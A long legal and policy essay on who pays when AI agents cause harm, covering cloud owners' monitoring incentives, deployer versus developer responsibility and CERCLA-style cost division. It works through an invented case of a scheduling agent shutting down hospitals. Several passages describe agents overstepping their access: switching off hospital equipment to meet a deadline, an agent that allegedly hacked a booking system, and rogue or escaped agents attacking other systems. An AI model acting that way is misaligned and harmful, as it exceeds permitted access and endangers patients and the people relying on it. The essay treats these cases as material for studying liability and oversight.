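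The Commerce Department has not finalized the proposal. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy from March 2025. The reporting duty came from an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but the identity checks came from an order Trump signed in 2021.

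Export controls now do some of what the proposal was meant to do. In January 2026 the Commerce Department made customer checks a condition of certain licences to export chips to China. The company receiving the chips must screen for unauthorised remote users, according to the Federal Register (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November, requires data centres to investigate who their customers are and who owns those customers. The owner or operator of an overseas data centre holding controlled American chips needs a licence if the centre starts to provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold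 at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power, counted across linked sites. That equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a tiny fraction of what Abilene has. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

These federal measures deal with foreign customers, and mostly with China. OpenAI's cloud providers would have learned nothing useful about its tests from them, and none of the measures compensates anyone. A hospital would also struggle to use a breach of an export rule as evidence of negligence, since Congress did not write export controls to protect hospitals from faulty agents.

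### Why an owner might prefer not to know

The Florida court used Google's safety research as evidence that Google knew the app was dangerous. A company that had never studied the risks of its chatbots would have been harder to sue. After *Fleet Factors*, lenders similarly complained that monitoring how borrowers handled hazardous waste could make them liable for it.

Suppose a cloud company could monitor its network for signs of rogue agents for $1 million a year. Without monitoring, its tenants' agents cause an average of $4 million of damage a year, and monitoring would prevent half of it. Under an ownership rule, the company is liable for the damage whether or not it monitors, so it spends $1 million to save $2 million. Under a knowing-help rule, it owes nothing while it stays ignorant. Monitoring would cost it $1 million and might give it the knowledge that makes it liable, so it has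 a reason not to monitor, even though monitoring would prevent $2 million of damage.

A rule that makes compute owners liable for participating in how a model runs discourages them from intervening more than from monitoring. A cluster manager that notices an agent probing other companies' systems could pause the job, change the agent's network access or demand that the developer restore a safeguard. Each of these is a decision about how the model runs, and a court might treat several of them together as participation.

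A shutdown duty like SB 1047's would give every large compute owner authority over its tenants' models. Under *Nurad*, that authority could make the owner an operator even if the owner never used it, so a law that imposes such a duty should also state that being able to shut down a model does not amount to control.

One remedy is to define knowledge to include deliberate ignorance. Export law already does this, and the 2024 proposal on customer checks did too. An owner that receives a credible warning and refuses to read it would count as knowing. The definition would not cover an owner that has no particular suspicion because it has never installed monitoring.

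Current law also discourages companies from reporting what they find. Cloud companies generally may not disclose customers' content or records to the government, so flagging suspicious behaviour carries a legal risk, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*. The best-known federal restriction, in the Stored Communications Act of 1986, has an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. That exception might not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which put nobody in physical danger.

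The Cloud Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced in June 2026 with John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the reports as voluntary and limited to customers associated with US adversaries. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole* (2026), Moolenaar says the bill will require companies to verify their users' identities, which is hard to reconcile with voluntary reporting. Under either description, a cloud company could not use the bill to report an American developer whose agents had escaped.

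### A protected list for compute owners

A list like the one Congress wrote for lenders might allow compute owners to:

- ask what a tenant is running, and require test results and incident reports under the lease;
- monitor traffic, power use and other signs that do not reveal content;
- warn the tenant and require it to fix a problem;
- pause a job or suspend an account in good faith;
- report a suspected danger to the authorities or to the company under attack.

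An owner would lose its protection if it chose the training data, set the model's safeguards or ran the model for customers. This list would give little protection to a marketplace, which already runs the model. It would help a cluster manager most, because the manager's engineers are close enough to the work to notice problems and could act on them without worrying that a court would later treat them as operators.

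The lenders' list covers participation, but a compute owner may also be liable because of what it knows. A rule that monitoring is not participation would therefore not solve Google's problem in *Garcia*. It would be better to protect the owner when it monitors, and withdraw that protection if it learns of a specific danger and does not take reasonable steps within a short time, than to exclude everything learned through protected monitoring from what counts as knowledge. That exclusion would go too far, because a cloud company could then watch an agent shut down one hospital after another and do nothing without risking liability.

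Those steps would depend on the service. A marketplace can close one account within minutes. A company leasing bare machines may only be able to cut off the developer's whole cluster, and if other hospitals depend on the same model, the shutdown could injure people. It may be reasonable for that company to call the developer urgently first, then disconnect the cluster if nobody answers.

A protected list also gives an owner no reason to begin monitoring. Lenders already have a reason, because contamination reduces the value of the land that secures the loan. Harm that a tenant's agent causes, to a hospital for example, doesn't reduce the value of a compute owner's chips.

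The same difficulty has arisen in copyright law. Congress offered internet companies a safe harbour from liability for their users' infringements if they met certain conditions, such as having a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. Companies had reason to accept because they expected to be liable otherwise. In *Cox*, Sotomayor warned that providers have little reason to meet the conditions once they face no realistic prospect of liability. A list for compute owners would have the same weakness in any state whose courts followed *Cox*. It would work only alongside a duty to do some minimum checking, or a liability rule that owners would have reason to fear if they didn't follow the list.

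### Porcaro's case for joint liability

The legal scholar Keith Porcaro (2026) suggests that the law might hold the hosting provider and the model's user jointly and severally liable for harm from testing or using a model, which would give hosts strong reason to fear liability. He wrote *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* eight days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack. Like Weil, he wants strict liability for advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, in the same class as blasting. He argues that it belongs in that class because its own developers say that models are getting better at hacking and that safeguards will always be imperfect.

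A court would then not have to work out from the latest research what a careful company would have done. The threat of large payments would push companies to develop better safeguards, and AI companies could no longer leave the public to bear the cost of their accidents. Porcaro admits that the claim might fail in court, because judges have traditionally applied this kind of liability to physical injury and property damage rather than stolen data or lost money. The hospitals' ruined scanners would count as property damage, but Hugging Face's copied code might not. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts are generally reluctant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities.

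Porcaro does not define a hosting provider or explain at length why one should pay. CERCLA's defenders would argue that the host profits from the activity, is easy to find and can raise its prices to cover the risk. But blasting law holds the blaster liable, and a company that leases bare machines is more like the quarry's owner, while a marketplace that runs the model is much closer to the blaster.

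A company that sees only power use and network traffic cannot tell whether an agent has gone rogue or is just busy, so the threat of liability would do little to help it prevent harm. This objection to liability isn't decisive, because the Bluff Road landlords had to pay even though they did not control the waste either. But it does make Porcaro's argument about incentives weak for bare machines, where the host can do little except choose its tenants and charge them more.

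Porcaro's rule would remove a host's reason to avoid looking at what its tenants do, but it might also give the host a reason to look at everything, which would be bad for privacy. A host that faced unlimited liability would want to see more, and it might insist on reading the requests and answers on its machines, including patients' records and lawyers' files. It might also refuse to rent to tenants who encrypt their data, as some now do, so that even the owner of the machine cannot read it.

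Answering for a tenant could also cost a host more than it earns from that tenant. Suppose a host makes $1 million a year in profit from a developer whose agent has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing the $1.2 billion loss. The expected loss is $1.2 million a year, which exceeds the profit. The host could raise the rent, buy insurance or demand an indemnity. OpenAI could probably give a valuable indemnity, but a university or a new company could not, and hosts might turn such tenants away, even careful ones. The host's expected cost would be lower if the developer could pay its share of the damages, because the host could recover that share through contribution.

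These objections are much weaker for a marketplace, which already receives the requests and so needs little extra access to customers' data. It can refuse a dangerous task, close an account, or add the cost of the risk to the price of each request. A legislature that adopted Porcaro's rule could reasonably start with marketplaces. For bare machines and most managed clusters, the better rule would require owners to identify their large tenants and keep a working way to shut them down. It would protect owners when they check on tenants, and hold them liable for damage they could have prevented after a specific warning.

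## When does responsibility move to the deployer?

A developer that sells access to its model is a supplier, and some of its customers will use the model to do harm. CERCLA holds some suppliers liable as arrangers, meaning companies that arranged for the disposal of their hazardous substances. Two pesticide cases show how far that category extends.

### Two pesticide cases

From 1974 until it went bankrupt in 1981, Aidex Corporation mixed pesticides at a plant in Mills County, Iowa. Manufacturers sent it active ingredients and specifications. Aidex mixed the ingredients with inert materials, packaged the result and shipped it to the manufacturers or their customers. The EPA later found deteriorating containers and contaminated soil and groundwater there. The EPA and the state of Iowa sought more than $10 million from eight manufacturers, six of them under CERCLA.

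The manufacturers replied that they had hired Aidex "to formulate, not to dispose", and that Aidex alone controlled the work. In *U.S. v. Aceto Agricultural Chemicals Corp* (1989), the Eighth Circuit let the claims go forward anyway. According to the complaint, the manufacturers owned the pesticide the whole time it was at the plant, and waste from spills, cleaning and bad batches was an "inherent" part of mixing it. If so, a manufacturer could not order the mixing without also ordering some waste. The court thought any other result would let companies "close their eyes" to how others disposed of their chemicals. It had to assume the allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the manufacturers were liable.

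The court contrasted them with sellers protected by the useful-product doctrine, under which a company that sells something for ordinary use is not an arranger just because the buyer eventually throws it away. Allis Chalmers, for example, sold transformers containing toxic PCBs to a Florida power company, which used them for about 40 years and then decided for itself where to dispose of them. But a company can't avoid liability by calling a disposal a sale. When General Electric sold used transformer oil to a dragstrip, which used it to keep the dust down, a court refused to dismiss New York's claim against General Electric.

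Shell's case fell between these two. It sold a pesticide called D-D to Brown & Bryant, a distributor in Arvin, California, and from the mid-1960s it required its distributors to store D-D in bulk tanks. Workers often spilled some when moving it between tanks and trucks, and the buckets they put under the hoses overflowed or fell over. Shell knew about the spills, and in the late 1970s it began giving distributors safety manuals and discounts for better equipment. It later required inspections. Brown & Bryant remained a sloppy operator and was insolvent by 1989.

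The Ninth Circuit held that Shell was an arranger because the spills were a foreseeable by-product of its sales. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Burlington Northern and Santa Fe Railway Company v. United States* (2009, published by FindLaw). It held that a company arranges for disposal only if it intends at least some of the substance to be disposed of. Knowing that spills will happen may be evidence of that intent, but is not enough by itself. Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, would have held Shell liable, though she thought the question was close.

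*Burlington Northern* weakened *Aceto*, in which the Eighth Circuit had rejected the manufacturers' argument that an arranger must intend to dispose of waste. A court might still reach the same result on the same facts by inferring intent from an order for work that always produces waste. The useful-product doctrine also still has limits. In 2019 the Eighth Circuit held that a company called Dico was an arranger because it had sold buildings contaminated with PCBs, knowing that the buyer would probably demolish them. Dico did not tell the buyer about the PCBs or an EPA clean-up order, according to Taft's *Corporation Held Liable as CERCLA Arranger For Knowingly Offloading Contaminated Buildings*. Lowenstein's *Sale of Contaminated Building Leads to CERCLA Arranger Liability* quotes the lower court's point that a company may sell something useful mainly to get rid of a liability, for instance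 when clean-up would cost far more than the sale price.

### Is selling model access like *Aceto* or like Shell?

A developer that sells access over the internet keeps ownership of its model, as the manufacturers in *Aceto* kept ownership of their pesticide. But the manufacturers paid Aidex to process their material, whereas the deployer pays the developer to do the processing. The deployer also supplies the data and instructions and takes the results, so it is closer to the manufacturers, and the developer is closer to Aidex. A customer can be an arranger, since the Eighth Circuit upheld arranger liability in 2001 for a company that had bought chemicals made at an Arkansas plant, according to ELR's *United States v. Hercules, Inc* (2001).

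A developer that releases its weights is more like Shell. It gives up control of a useful product, knowing that some users will do harm with it, and its usage policy works much like Shell's safety manuals. Under *Burlington Northern*, it would not be an arranger unless it intended the harm. A developer would be more like Dico if it decided a model was too dangerous to run, then sold it to another firm without explaining why.

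An arranger rule would be a poor choice for AI because it depends on intent, and hardly any company intends its agent to damage a hospital. Under CERCLA, courts use the useful-product doctrine to distinguish selling a chemical from disposing of waste. AI has no such distinction, since a model usually causes harm while doing the work someone bought it to do. Product liability and negligence address that situation directly and do not require intent. In a negligence case, Shell could have cited its manuals and discounts in its defence, but its knowledge of the spills would have counted against it.

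### What a deployer can change

Courts and legislators mainly use three tests to decide whether a downstream company should be legally responsible for a product. Under the substantial modification test, a company that changes the product enough is responsible as a maker. The misuse test covers use against the maker's instructions, especially in ways the maker could not have foreseen. The control test depends on who decided what the product could access and who would supervise it. The table applies these tests to five things a deployer might do with a model.

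| Deployer's action | Substantial modification? | Misuse? | Control of the setting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes instructions for the model | No | Only if it asks for something the developer prohibits | Some |
| Fine-tunes the model through the developer's service | Sometimes | Only if it trains for prohibited behaviour | No more than before |
| Gives an agent access to accounts | No | If the developer warned against that kind of access | Yes |
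| Removes safeguards | Usually | Usually, if the terms forbid it | Yes, over the risks the safeguards addressed |
| Runs open weights on its own computers | Not merely by running them | Only if it goes against the licence or instructions | Almost complete |

Fine-tuning is hard to classify because many developers sell it as a service. According to Lanphear, a product liability lawyer, the AI LEAD Act would move responsibility to the deployer only for changes that the developer did not authorise or anticipate. A developer that sells fine-tuning has anticipated it.

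European regulators use computing power as a rough test of whether a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. This is a bad measure of danger, because a company can train away a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that computing.

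Giving a model access to accounts often matters more than modifying it. A model that could otherwise only give a hospital bad advice can turn off the cooling if it has an administrator's password. A rule that depended only on modification would therefore ignore the deployer's most important decision. But some agents reach systems that nobody gave them access to. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian case in which a user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. That user is harder to blame for the agent's access than a company that gives an agent its passwords.

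Even a large modification should shift responsibility only for the harm it causes. If a deployer removes a filter on violent language and its agent then deletes a customer's database, removing the filter did not cause the loss. The Future of Life Institute's product bill has a causation condition of this kind. With open weights, the developer may also have foreseen that users would remove the safeguards, and the developer still created any fault that was already in the weights.

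### Article 25 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates the companies that provide and use AI, and Article 25 specifies when a downstream company takes over a provider's duties. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and some that control critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider if it:

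- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these requires no change to the model. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants could become a provider, with duties that include a formal assessment of whether the system complies with the act.

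The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Amendments made in July 2026 specify that the original provider must share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider technical access for testing. These duties partly answer the objection that deployers cannot test models they did not make.

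However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Many developers will be tempted to say so in their terms of service. But under the Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk use that a company promotes in its marketing would count as part of the system's intended purpose whatever the terms say, according to datalawgy in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The company would then be the provider of a high-risk system from the start.

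Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools, components and services. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if they publish the models' weights. "Services" might be broad enough to include the cloud company that runs the model.

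None of this applies yet. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for the uses listed in the act, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, which include Article 25. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) adds that the extra time is meant to let standards bodies finish their work. Guidelines on substantial modification were also unfinished in June, when the think tank CERRE published *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

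Article 25 does not give an injured person a right to compensation. A breach of the act's safety rules could still help someone suing under the new product liability directive, because the court could then presume that the product was defective.

### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known decision against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

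Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

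The case was easy because the airline had given its customers the chatbot and knew its own fares. Moffatt did not sue the software's maker, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether the maker was also responsible. The tribunal's decision does not bind other courts.

### A supplier that screens job applicants

In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, Derek Mobley sued the supplier of recruitment software rather than the employers that used it. He had applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time, often within minutes. He alleged discrimination by race, age and disability. Federal employment law covers employers and their agents, meaning people or companies that act on their behalf. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent, because its software allegedly took part in hiring decisions by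 recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

*Algorithm as Agent*, a law review essay by Chang, argues that what matters is who has the power to decide. A software company is the employer's agent if its software rejects applicants before any person sees their files, but not if it only supplies a spreadsheet that the employer uses to filter out everyone over 40. The case is harder when the software only recommends candidates, and Chang would look at whether recruiters ever overrule it. A developer that only publishes weights would not be the employer's agent, because the employer has delegated nothing to it.

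In May 2025 Lin let the case proceed as a nationwide collective action on the age claim. The action covers software that had processed about 1.1 billion applications. On 22 June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability depended on its customers' liability. Under California's employment law, an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf. In July she refused to let Workday appeal a ruling on the age claims early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

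In *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, Fellows (2026) warns employers that they are still likely to be sued themselves. If Mobley wins, the supplier will be liable as well as the deployer. Mobley's theory has limited use outside employment because it relies on laws that expressly cover agents, and the hospitals in the invented case have no such law.

### Blaming the AI

Air Canada's argument would now fail in California under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

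The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316's prohibition narrow. A defendant may still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. Although a developer cannot blame its model, the developer and deployer can still blame each other. AB 316 does not specify which of them should pay or create a new right to sue.

The barred defence may be hard to distinguish from the permitted ones. A defendant can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, and the same evidence could support both arguments. Foreseeability, however, depends on what the company knew or should have known, so the injured person can respond with the company's test results and earlier incidents.

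A company that only rents out computers probably has not developed, modified or used the AI, so the bar might not apply to it. That would help the company little, because its better defence is that it did nothing wrong.

### Who could have prevented the harm?

The deployer chooses the task, decides which accounts an agent may use and can require a person to approve dangerous steps. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot learn which switches matter in every hospital, factory and bank. If it were legally responsible for harm in all of these places, it might stop selling to small or unusual customers.

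The developer, however, is usually the only company that can examine the model thoroughly and repair it. It sees failures across all its customers, while each deployer sees only a few. Suppose a model sometimes switches off equipment to meet a deadline, and the developer could correct this for $20 million. If 2,000 deployers each had to spend $50,000 guarding against the same fault, they would spend $100 million in total, and some would never notice the fault. If only deployers were liable, the developer would have little reason to spend the $20 million unless customers could compare models and switch.

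Customers often cannot make that comparison. Chang notes that employers cannot inspect the rules Workday's software uses to make decisions. Maatman and colleagues' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* reports that the applicants suing Workday asked for its bias tests, and that a judge refused the request in May 2026 because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results. A deployer can run its own tests, but it may miss faults that appear rarely or under conditions it did not think to try.

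The deployer is better placed to take a precaution that depends on the setting. For example, adding an approval step to one hospital scheduling agent might cost $50,000. The developer could never write a suitable approval rule for every possible use of its model, so the deployer should be responsible if it leaves that step out. It makes sense to hold the developer responsible for general faults in the model and for failing to disclose them, and the deployer responsible for the access it grants and the checks it omits.

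Many accidents will involve both the developer and the deployer. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to harm. Negligence law allows this, because one company's carelessness does not usually excuse another's. Article 25 instead replaces one provider with another. This suits a regulator that wants one company to complete the paperwork, but is less helpful to a victim who needs someone able to pay.

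### The hospitals' claims

In the invented case, the software firm that built the scheduling agent faces the clearest risk of liability. It let the agent use any credentials a customer supplied and switch things off without anyone's approval. It should have expected a company that maintains hospital equipment to give the agent access to important systems. The hospitals would have a good negligence claim against the software firm whether or not it had altered the model.

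The maintenance company is a user in this chain, but it gave the agent the credentials and set the goal of fitting a year's work into one month, which are decisions a deployer often makes. It probably knew which systems regulated power and cooling. If the company could have limited the agent's access to the maintenance calendar, the hospitals could argue that giving it more was careless. The company could reply that it had bought a scheduling product and had no reason to expect it to turn off a hospital.

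The developer's responsibility depends largely on what it learned from testing. If tests showed that the model sometimes disabled equipment when it was short of time, and the developer released it without a warning, much of the responsibility should stay with the developer, because the software firm could not easily have discovered the problem. If careful testing had revealed no such behavior, a negligence claim against the developer would be much weaker. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. The hospitals might then recover nothing from the developer unless they could prove a defect.

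The developer might also cite terms that forbade connecting the model to medical or building equipment. Those terms would help if the developer had stated them clearly and enforced them, but much less if its website had advertised the model for hospital maintenance.

Suppose the software firm had fine-tuned the model to ask for confirmation less often, because customers found the questions annoying. The developer would say that this change caused the shutdowns. The parties could test that claim by giving the original and altered models the same task many times in a simulated hospital. If the original nearly always asked before switching off the cooling and the altered version did not, responsibility should move largely to the software firm. If both versions switched it off about equally often, the developer would have little basis for blaming the fine-tuning.

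## How is the bill divided among several liable companies?

If the hospitals in the invented case won against the developer, the software firm and the maintenance company, a court would have to decide how much the hospitals could collect from each company and how much the companies owed one another. Courts have dealt with both problems under CERCLA for decades, because a dump often has several polluters and some of them may be bankrupt.

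### When a company can pay for only its own part

The courts took the basic rule from general tort law. When several companies, acting independently, cause one harm, each pays only for its own part if there is a reasonable basis for dividing the harm by what each contributed. Lawyers call such a harm divisible. If the harm is not divisible, each company is liable for all of it. A company that wants to pay less must prove that the harm is divisible. For example, if two factories dumped the same solvent, and delivery records show 300 drums from one and 100 from the other, a court might split the bill 75 to 25. Without those records, either factory may have to pay the full bill.

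The best-known example comes from *Burlington Northern*, the Supreme Court decision that cleared Shell over the spills in Arvin, California. Two railroads owned a small parcel next to Brown & Bryant's land and had leased it to the distributor for 13 years, so they were liable as owners. The governments that cleaned up the site wanted the railroads to pay for all of it, and the railroads wanted to pay nothing. Neither side offered the trial judge a way to divide the bill, so the judge devised one from three figures, which appear in the opinion FindLaw published:

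- the railroads' parcel made up 19% of the site's area;
- the lease covered about 45% of the time that Brown & Bryant operated there;
- only two of the three main pollutants needed cleaning up because of spills on the parcel, and those two accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination.

Multiplying 0.19 by 0.45 by 0.66 gives 0.056, which the judge rounded to 6% and then raised by half, to 9%, to allow for error. The governments had spent more than $8 million by 1998, so the railroads' share of that was about $720,000.

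The Supreme Court upheld the 9% share. It accepted that the evidence for the two-thirds figure was thin, but thought this harmless because the land and time figures alone also give about 9%. There was also evidence that spills on the parcel had caused no more than a tenth of the contamination. Justice Ginsburg would have sent the case back because the governments had never had a chance to answer a method the judge invented after the trial. Because Brown & Bryant was insolvent and Shell had been cleared, the public had to pay the rest.

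Mugdan (2010), in *The Burlington Court's Flawed Arithmetic*, uses a simpler site to show the flaw in this method. Two companies own the site in turn for ten years each, and each spills a similar amount of its own chemical, so each should pay half. The judge's formula multiplies each company's 100% of the land by its 50% of the time and 50% of the chemicals, so each pays only 25% and nobody pays the other half. Mugdan, a Superfund official at the EPA, suggests that a court that insists on the formula should at least scale the shares to total 100%. If Brown & Bryant and the railroads were the only parties, scaling would change their shares from 81% and 6% to 93.1% and 6.9%.

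Counting acre-years would also avoid the problem. The railroads' 0.9 acres for 13 years come to about 12 acre-years, and Brown & Bryant's 3.8 acres for 29 years come to about 110, so the railroads' share is just under 10%. So the judge's answer was reasonable, even though the method was not. If anything, 10% is too high, because the worst pollution was in a sump and a pond at the far end of Brown & Bryant's land.

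### Land, time and volume for an AI system

Computers are the closest equivalent to land, but they are a poor measure of who caused the harm. In the invented case, the cloud company supplied all the chips for the whole time, so a formula based on machines and time would assign it 100% of a loss that its machines did nothing unusual to cause. Dividing the loss by training compute works no better. If the developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train the model and the software firm used 10²² to fine-tune it, the software firm's share would be about 0.03%, even if the fine-tuning made the agent stop asking for confirmation.

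The agent's recorded actions are a better equivalent of volume. If agents from two unconnected firms had each shut down different hospitals, a court could use the logs to identify which agent shut down which hospital and divide the loss accordingly.

Damage can also be divided by time if a company becomes responsible only partway through. Suppose 400 hospitals lost $3 million each, and the cloud company ignored a warning call from one of them after the first 20 had lost power. The company could argue that it had no part in the first $60 million of damage because it had not yet been warned when those 20 hospitals lost power. It would still be liable for up to $1.14 billion for the rest.

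The developer, the software firm and the maintenance company can't make that argument. Each shutdown required the developer's model to initiate it, the software firm's product to allow it, and the maintenance company's password to give the model access. In *Burlington Northern*, the government's lawyer told the justices that the crucial question was what the clean-up would have cost if the railroads' parcel had been the only source. Here, removing any one of the three contributions would have prevented the whole loss, so there is no basis for dividing it. Under CERCLA's approach, each of the three companies would owe the hospitals the full $1.2 billion. They may owe less under state tort law, because many states have abolished or limited joint and several liability.

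### What the companies owe one another

Once a company has paid more than its share, it can sue the others for contribution. Fairness plays no part in deciding whether a harm is divisible, but it is central to contribution. Section 113(f) of CERCLA, in the U.S. Code, lets a court divide the costs using whatever "equitable factors" it considers appropriate. Courts typically start from six factors, according to Taft's *Analyzing Contribution Claims Under § 113(f) of CERCLA*. They are called the Gore factors because Al Gore proposed them while he was in the House of Representatives. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *United States v. Vertac Chemical Corp* (1999) lists them:

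- whether the parties can show which part of the pollution was theirs;
- the amount of waste;
- how toxic it was;
- how involved each party was in producing, moving, treating or storing it;
- how much care each party took;
- how far each party cooperated with officials to prevent harm.

Involvement, care and cooperation are easy to apply to AI. A court could ask what the developer tested before release, whether the software firm limited the agent's access, and who handed over logs promptly when the hospitals began to fail. Toxicity might correspond to how dangerous the model's abilities were. The amount of waste has no good equivalent when several companies contributed to the same shutdown.

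The Future of Life Institute's two model bills each list their own factors for dividing costs. Under the frontier product bill, a court would consider how much each company contributed to the model's abilities or use, how much its decisions contributed to the defect, what it could find out about the model's risks, and how close its actions were to the harm. The catastrophic-harm bill divides costs only among frontier developers, and only by how much and how directly each one contributed to the harm. A developer that tested its model for months would get no credit for it, even if the other developer hardly tested at all. Ignoring care makes less sense between developers than when victims sue. The bill is meant to spare victims from proving fault, and giving the more careful developer a smaller share would not hurt them.

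### Dividing $1.2 billion

Suppose a court finds all four companies in the invented case liable, including the cloud company because it ignored the hospital's call. To keep the example simple, suppose the court also treats the whole loss as one harm. It assigns 55% of the responsibility to the developer, 30% to the deployer (the software firm), 10% to the cloud company and 5% to the customer (the maintenance company). These percentages are also invented.

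If the deployer is insolvent, its $360 million becomes an orphan share. To spread that share in proportion, the court divides each remaining company's percentage by 70, the sum of those percentages. The developer pays 55/70 of the bill, the cloud company 10/70 and the customer 5/70.

| Company | Assumed share | All can pay | Deployer insolvent, its share spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 55% | $660 million | $943 million |
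| Deployer | 30% | $360 million | Nothing |
| Cloud company | 10% | $120 million | $171 million |
| Customer | 5% | $60 million | $86 million |

The Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law, divides the entire cost by fault among the solvent parties before the court. If the share of insolvent or absent parties (the "orphan share") is 30%, every solvent company pays about 43% more than its own share. If the party that sued was partly at fault, it also bears part of the orphan share. *Nonparties' Responsibility Under CERCLA* (1992) recommended this approach for hazardous waste.

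CERCLA allows courts to spread an orphan share but does not require them to. In *United States v. Kramer* (1997), the original defendants brought other companies into the case and wanted them to bear some of any orphan share. The federal district court in New Jersey ruled that it could use equitable factors to assign part of that share to the added companies if they were liable.

The rule matters a great deal to a rich company with a small share. Suppose the hospitals collect everything from the cloud company, and the court leaves the orphan share with whoever paid first. The cloud company recovers $660 million from the developer and $60 million from the customer, and bears the remaining $480 million, four times its share. Persuading the court to reduce its share from 10% to 8% would save it only $24 million.

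### When one company settles

CERCLA rewards companies that settle with the government. Under section 113(f)(2), if a company settles with the federal government or a state, the other liable companies cannot seek contribution from it for matters the settlement covers. Their liability falls only by the amount the settling company paid, even if its fair share was larger.

Suppose the same rule applied to the hospitals, and the cloud company settled with them for $50 million when its share would have been $120 million. The other companies would still owe $1.15 billion, including the $70 million the cloud company avoided. Each would have a strong reason to settle early, before another company did so for less than its share. Under the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, the hospitals' claim would instead fall by the cloud company's full share, to $1.08 billion, so the hospitals would bear the $70 million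 shortfall.

Section 113(f)(2) doesn't cover settlements between private parties, and the appeals courts disagree about how to treat them. In *Akzo v. Aigner*, the Seventh Circuit chose to deduct the amount paid, partly to spare judges a complicated inquiry into the responsibility of companies no longer in the case (Environmental Law Reporter, 1999). The Ninth Circuit lets trial judges choose whichever method they find fairest, according to the law firm K&L Gates. The hospitals are private parties, so this disagreement is more relevant to them than the rule for government settlements.

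### The same loss under the two model bills

Under the Future of Life Institute's catastrophic-harm bill, the division above would not matter to the hospitals. Only frontier developers are liable under the bill, so the developer would owe the whole $1.2 billion, and the deployer's insolvency would cost the hospitals nothing. The developer could seek contribution under the bill only from other frontier developers. It could still try to recover money from the deployer, the cloud company and the customer under general state law, since the bill does not change their other liabilities, but the bill does not address whether such a claim would succeed.

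The frontier product bill could lead to a split like the one in the table if the hospitals prove the model was defective and the cloud company counts as a distributor. If the cloud company is not a distributor, the other three must also cover its 10%. With the deployer insolvent, the developer would then pay $1.1 billion and the customer $100 million.

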